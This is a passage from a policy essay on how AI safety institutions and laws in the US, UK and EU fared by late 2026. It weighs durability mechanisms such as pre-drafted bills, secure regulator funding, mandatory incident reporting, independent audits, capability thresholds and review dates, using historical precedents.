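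By the autumn its staff were also answering to the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House because coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor. Critics quoted by ABC News fear that politics will affect the centre's findings, while others think that being closer to Trump could bring it more money and prominence. The centre's reports stopped before the planned move, but some months after Lutnick had reportedly invited two White House officials to help manage the centre. The order of events therefore does little to show whether White House involvement stopped the reports.

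The British institute also moved closer to the centre of government, and in that case the result was a published letter. Being close to the head of government seems to amplify whatever that person already wants from the institution.

CAISSI has kept working. In October, Scale AI released a test it had developed with the centre, made up of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*). Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it and found that they usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. The partnership dates from February 2025, so one product of the earlier attention was still yielding useful results under the centre's third name.

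In June the House science committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte that would write the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A statute would make the centre harder to abolish, but Congress would still have to vote separately to provide the money, usually every year. A president could also still leave the director's job empty.

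### The EU's postponed duties

The European Union had gone further than either country, because its AI Act is binding law. The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Those for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants or helps run critical infrastructure, were due to start in August 2026.

A new EU law postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of them would have applied. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that they will now start in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The European Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025, partly because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were late.

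The delay has little direct effect on loss of control, which falls mostly under the rules for general-purpose models. But it shows a weakness in any law with a distant start date. Legislators who would be embarrassed to repeal the law can postpone it instead, and by then the public that wanted it may have stopped paying attention.

Peters and Hogwood's terms describe organisations, so they fit laws only loosely.

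| Result of earlier attention to AI | State in December 2026 | Closest term |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute | New name, more emphasis on security, larger budget | Maintained |
| US AI Safety Institute | Third name, changed mission, no permanent head | Replaced |
| President Biden's executive order | Rescinded by President Trump | Ended |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | In force | Maintained |
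| EU duties for high-risk uses | Postponed by 16 months or less | None fits well |

The British institute is a borderline case. Peters and Hogwood count an organisation as maintained only if it keeps the same task, and the government removed bias from the institute's remit. But Kyle's claim that the new name only described work the institute was already doing supports calling it maintained.

Three of the five survived in a recognisable form, so Downs was mostly right about persistence. But the American centre also survived, and it stopped publishing its findings, so survival alone is not enough. It is harder to design something that keeps doing its job when ministers and voters are busy with other things, and people who work on AI policy propose several ways to do it.

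### Bills drafted before a crisis

Drafting a bill early helps because a finished bill can pass even if public attention is brief. The American drug law of 1962 is a good precedent. Senator Estes Kefauver had investigated drug companies' prices since 1959, and by the summer of 1962 his bill was in trouble. In July the Washington Post reported how Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, had kept thalidomide off the American market. The sedative had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. President Kennedy signed a version of the bill less than three months later. Since then companies have had to prove that a new drug works before they can sell it.

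The main objection to drafting bills in advance is that a draft may address a different problem from the one the crisis exposes. Thalidomide was a safety scandal, and an older law had already let Kelsey block the drug on safety grounds. Meanwhile, Kefauver's limits on drug patents, which were meant to lower prices, were dropped from his bill. Likewise, after an attack with a biological weapon, the only AI bill Congress has ready could be one written to address runaway agents.

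Early drafting should reduce the hasty mistakes that Peters and Hogwood describe, though perhaps by less than hoped, because few people with power read a bill closely until it has a chance of passing. Serious objections may still come in the last few weeks.

### Regulators with secure funds

A standing regulator employs people to keep thinking about a danger when nobody else is. Car safety is the usual precedent. Congress passed a vehicle safety law in 1966, a year after Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* made the subject famous. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which grew out of that law, still runs crash tests, publishes the data and sets national standards, as ABC News points out. In 2015 the agency estimated that vehicle safety technologies had saved more than 600,000 American lives since 1960. The figure is the agency's own and includes features that carmakers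 would have added anyway, but even a small fraction of it would be a large result.

The standard objection is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. AI agencies are exposed to this because they need the companies' models, computing power and former staff. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, for example, will get £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to HM Treasury. The lab is a research centre, not a regulator, but a regulator with the same backers would find it awkward to order OpenAI or Anthropic to stop training a model.

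Secure funding protects an agency better when legislators lose interest in it than when they oppose it. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and let it draw its budget from the Federal Reserve so that it wouldn't depend on yearly votes. In 2025, Congress cut the cap on that funding by almost half, and the bureau's acting director told staff to stop nearly all their work.

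### Mandatory incident reports and audits

If developers had to report accidents and near misses, journalists would have a regular figure to cite, which coverage of loss of control lacks. Officials would also learn about problems that never reach the news.

Denmark changed its aviation law in 2001 to require pilots and air traffic controllers to report safety incidents, in exchange for confidentiality and protection from punishment for honest mistakes. The air traffic control service received about 15 reports in the year before the change and more than 900 in the first year after it. Flying hadn't become that much more dangerous, so controllers must have left many incidents unreported before.

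Reporting works only if people who know about an incident are willing to speak. Former employees told the Commons committee that contracts and financial and commercial pressure can discourage AI company staff from raising concerns. The committee listed the lack of mandatory reporting among ten weaknesses in Britain's safeguards (Society for Computers & Law). The government has said only that it will consider how companies could report serious AI incidents and near misses, using the regime in its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. That bill covers essential services such as hospitals and utilities, so an accident inside a developer's laboratory might fall outside it.

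Audits have a different problem, which is who picks the auditor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that claims about the safety of AI systems still rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or on assessors they choose. It proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. Letting AI developers hire their own auditors would repeat an arrangement that failed in accounting. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while also earning large consulting fees from it, and approved its accounts until shortly before Enron collapsed in 2001. The next year Congress created a public board to inspect audit firms.

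### Thresholds that trigger duties

A threshold lets legislators decide once, while they are paying attention, what must happen later. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer then has extra duties without parliament needing to vote again.

American banking has used the same idea since 1991. After hundreds of savings institutions had failed, Congress told regulators to restrict a bank when its capital fell below set levels, and generally to close it within 90 days if tangible equity dropped to 2% of assets. Congress wanted to stop regulators from waiting in the hope that a weak bank would recover. The crisis that began in 2008 was the rule's first severe test. In 2011 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the rule had not prevented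 widespread losses to the deposit insurance fund. Capital tends to fall only after loans have gone bad, so the rule prompted regulators to act too late.

This difficulty is worse for AI, because the right threshold changes as the technology does. A developer that learns to train models more efficiently can build a dangerous one while staying below a limit on training calculations. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* instead proposes capability thresholds, and developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each one. It suggests basing the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity tracks ability more directly than a count of training calculations does. But OpenAI would have to obey the measure it proposes, and it accepts that interpreting the standards will take some judgment. Once officials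 have to judge whether a developer has passed a threshold, the duty is no longer automatic, and a busy or reluctant official can put off deciding.

The Commons committee suggests a broader trigger, under which a material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would require the developer to have it reassessed. This trigger is less likely to go out of date than a fixed number, but it is easier to dispute whether it has been met.

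### Review dates

Some laws come up for review on a fixed date. DSIT, for instance, plans to review the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill after it takes effect to see whether Britain's cyber defences have improved. Scheduled reviews of AI laws would let legislators correct rules that they wrote in a hurry or that new models have made useless.

An expiry date makes a law less likely to survive after attention moves on. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic assault weapons for ten years. To keep the ban, Congress had to pass it again, and in September 2004 it let the ban expire, although polls found that most Americans wanted it to continue. An expiry date helps a law's opponents because the law lapses if legislators are too busy to renew it. A law with no expiry date stays in force unless legislators find time to change it.

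Even if a law has no expiry date, a scheduled review gives lobbyists an opening, because they will remember the date after most voters have forgotten it. That is a reason to have an independent body carry out the review and publish its evidence before legislators amend the law. Reviews are still worth having, because a safety law that nobody revisits for ten years would be regulating models that no longer exist. Frontier models change every few months, so an AI law's technical rules probably need review every year or so, by an agency that can update them without waiting for Congress or Parliament to find the time.
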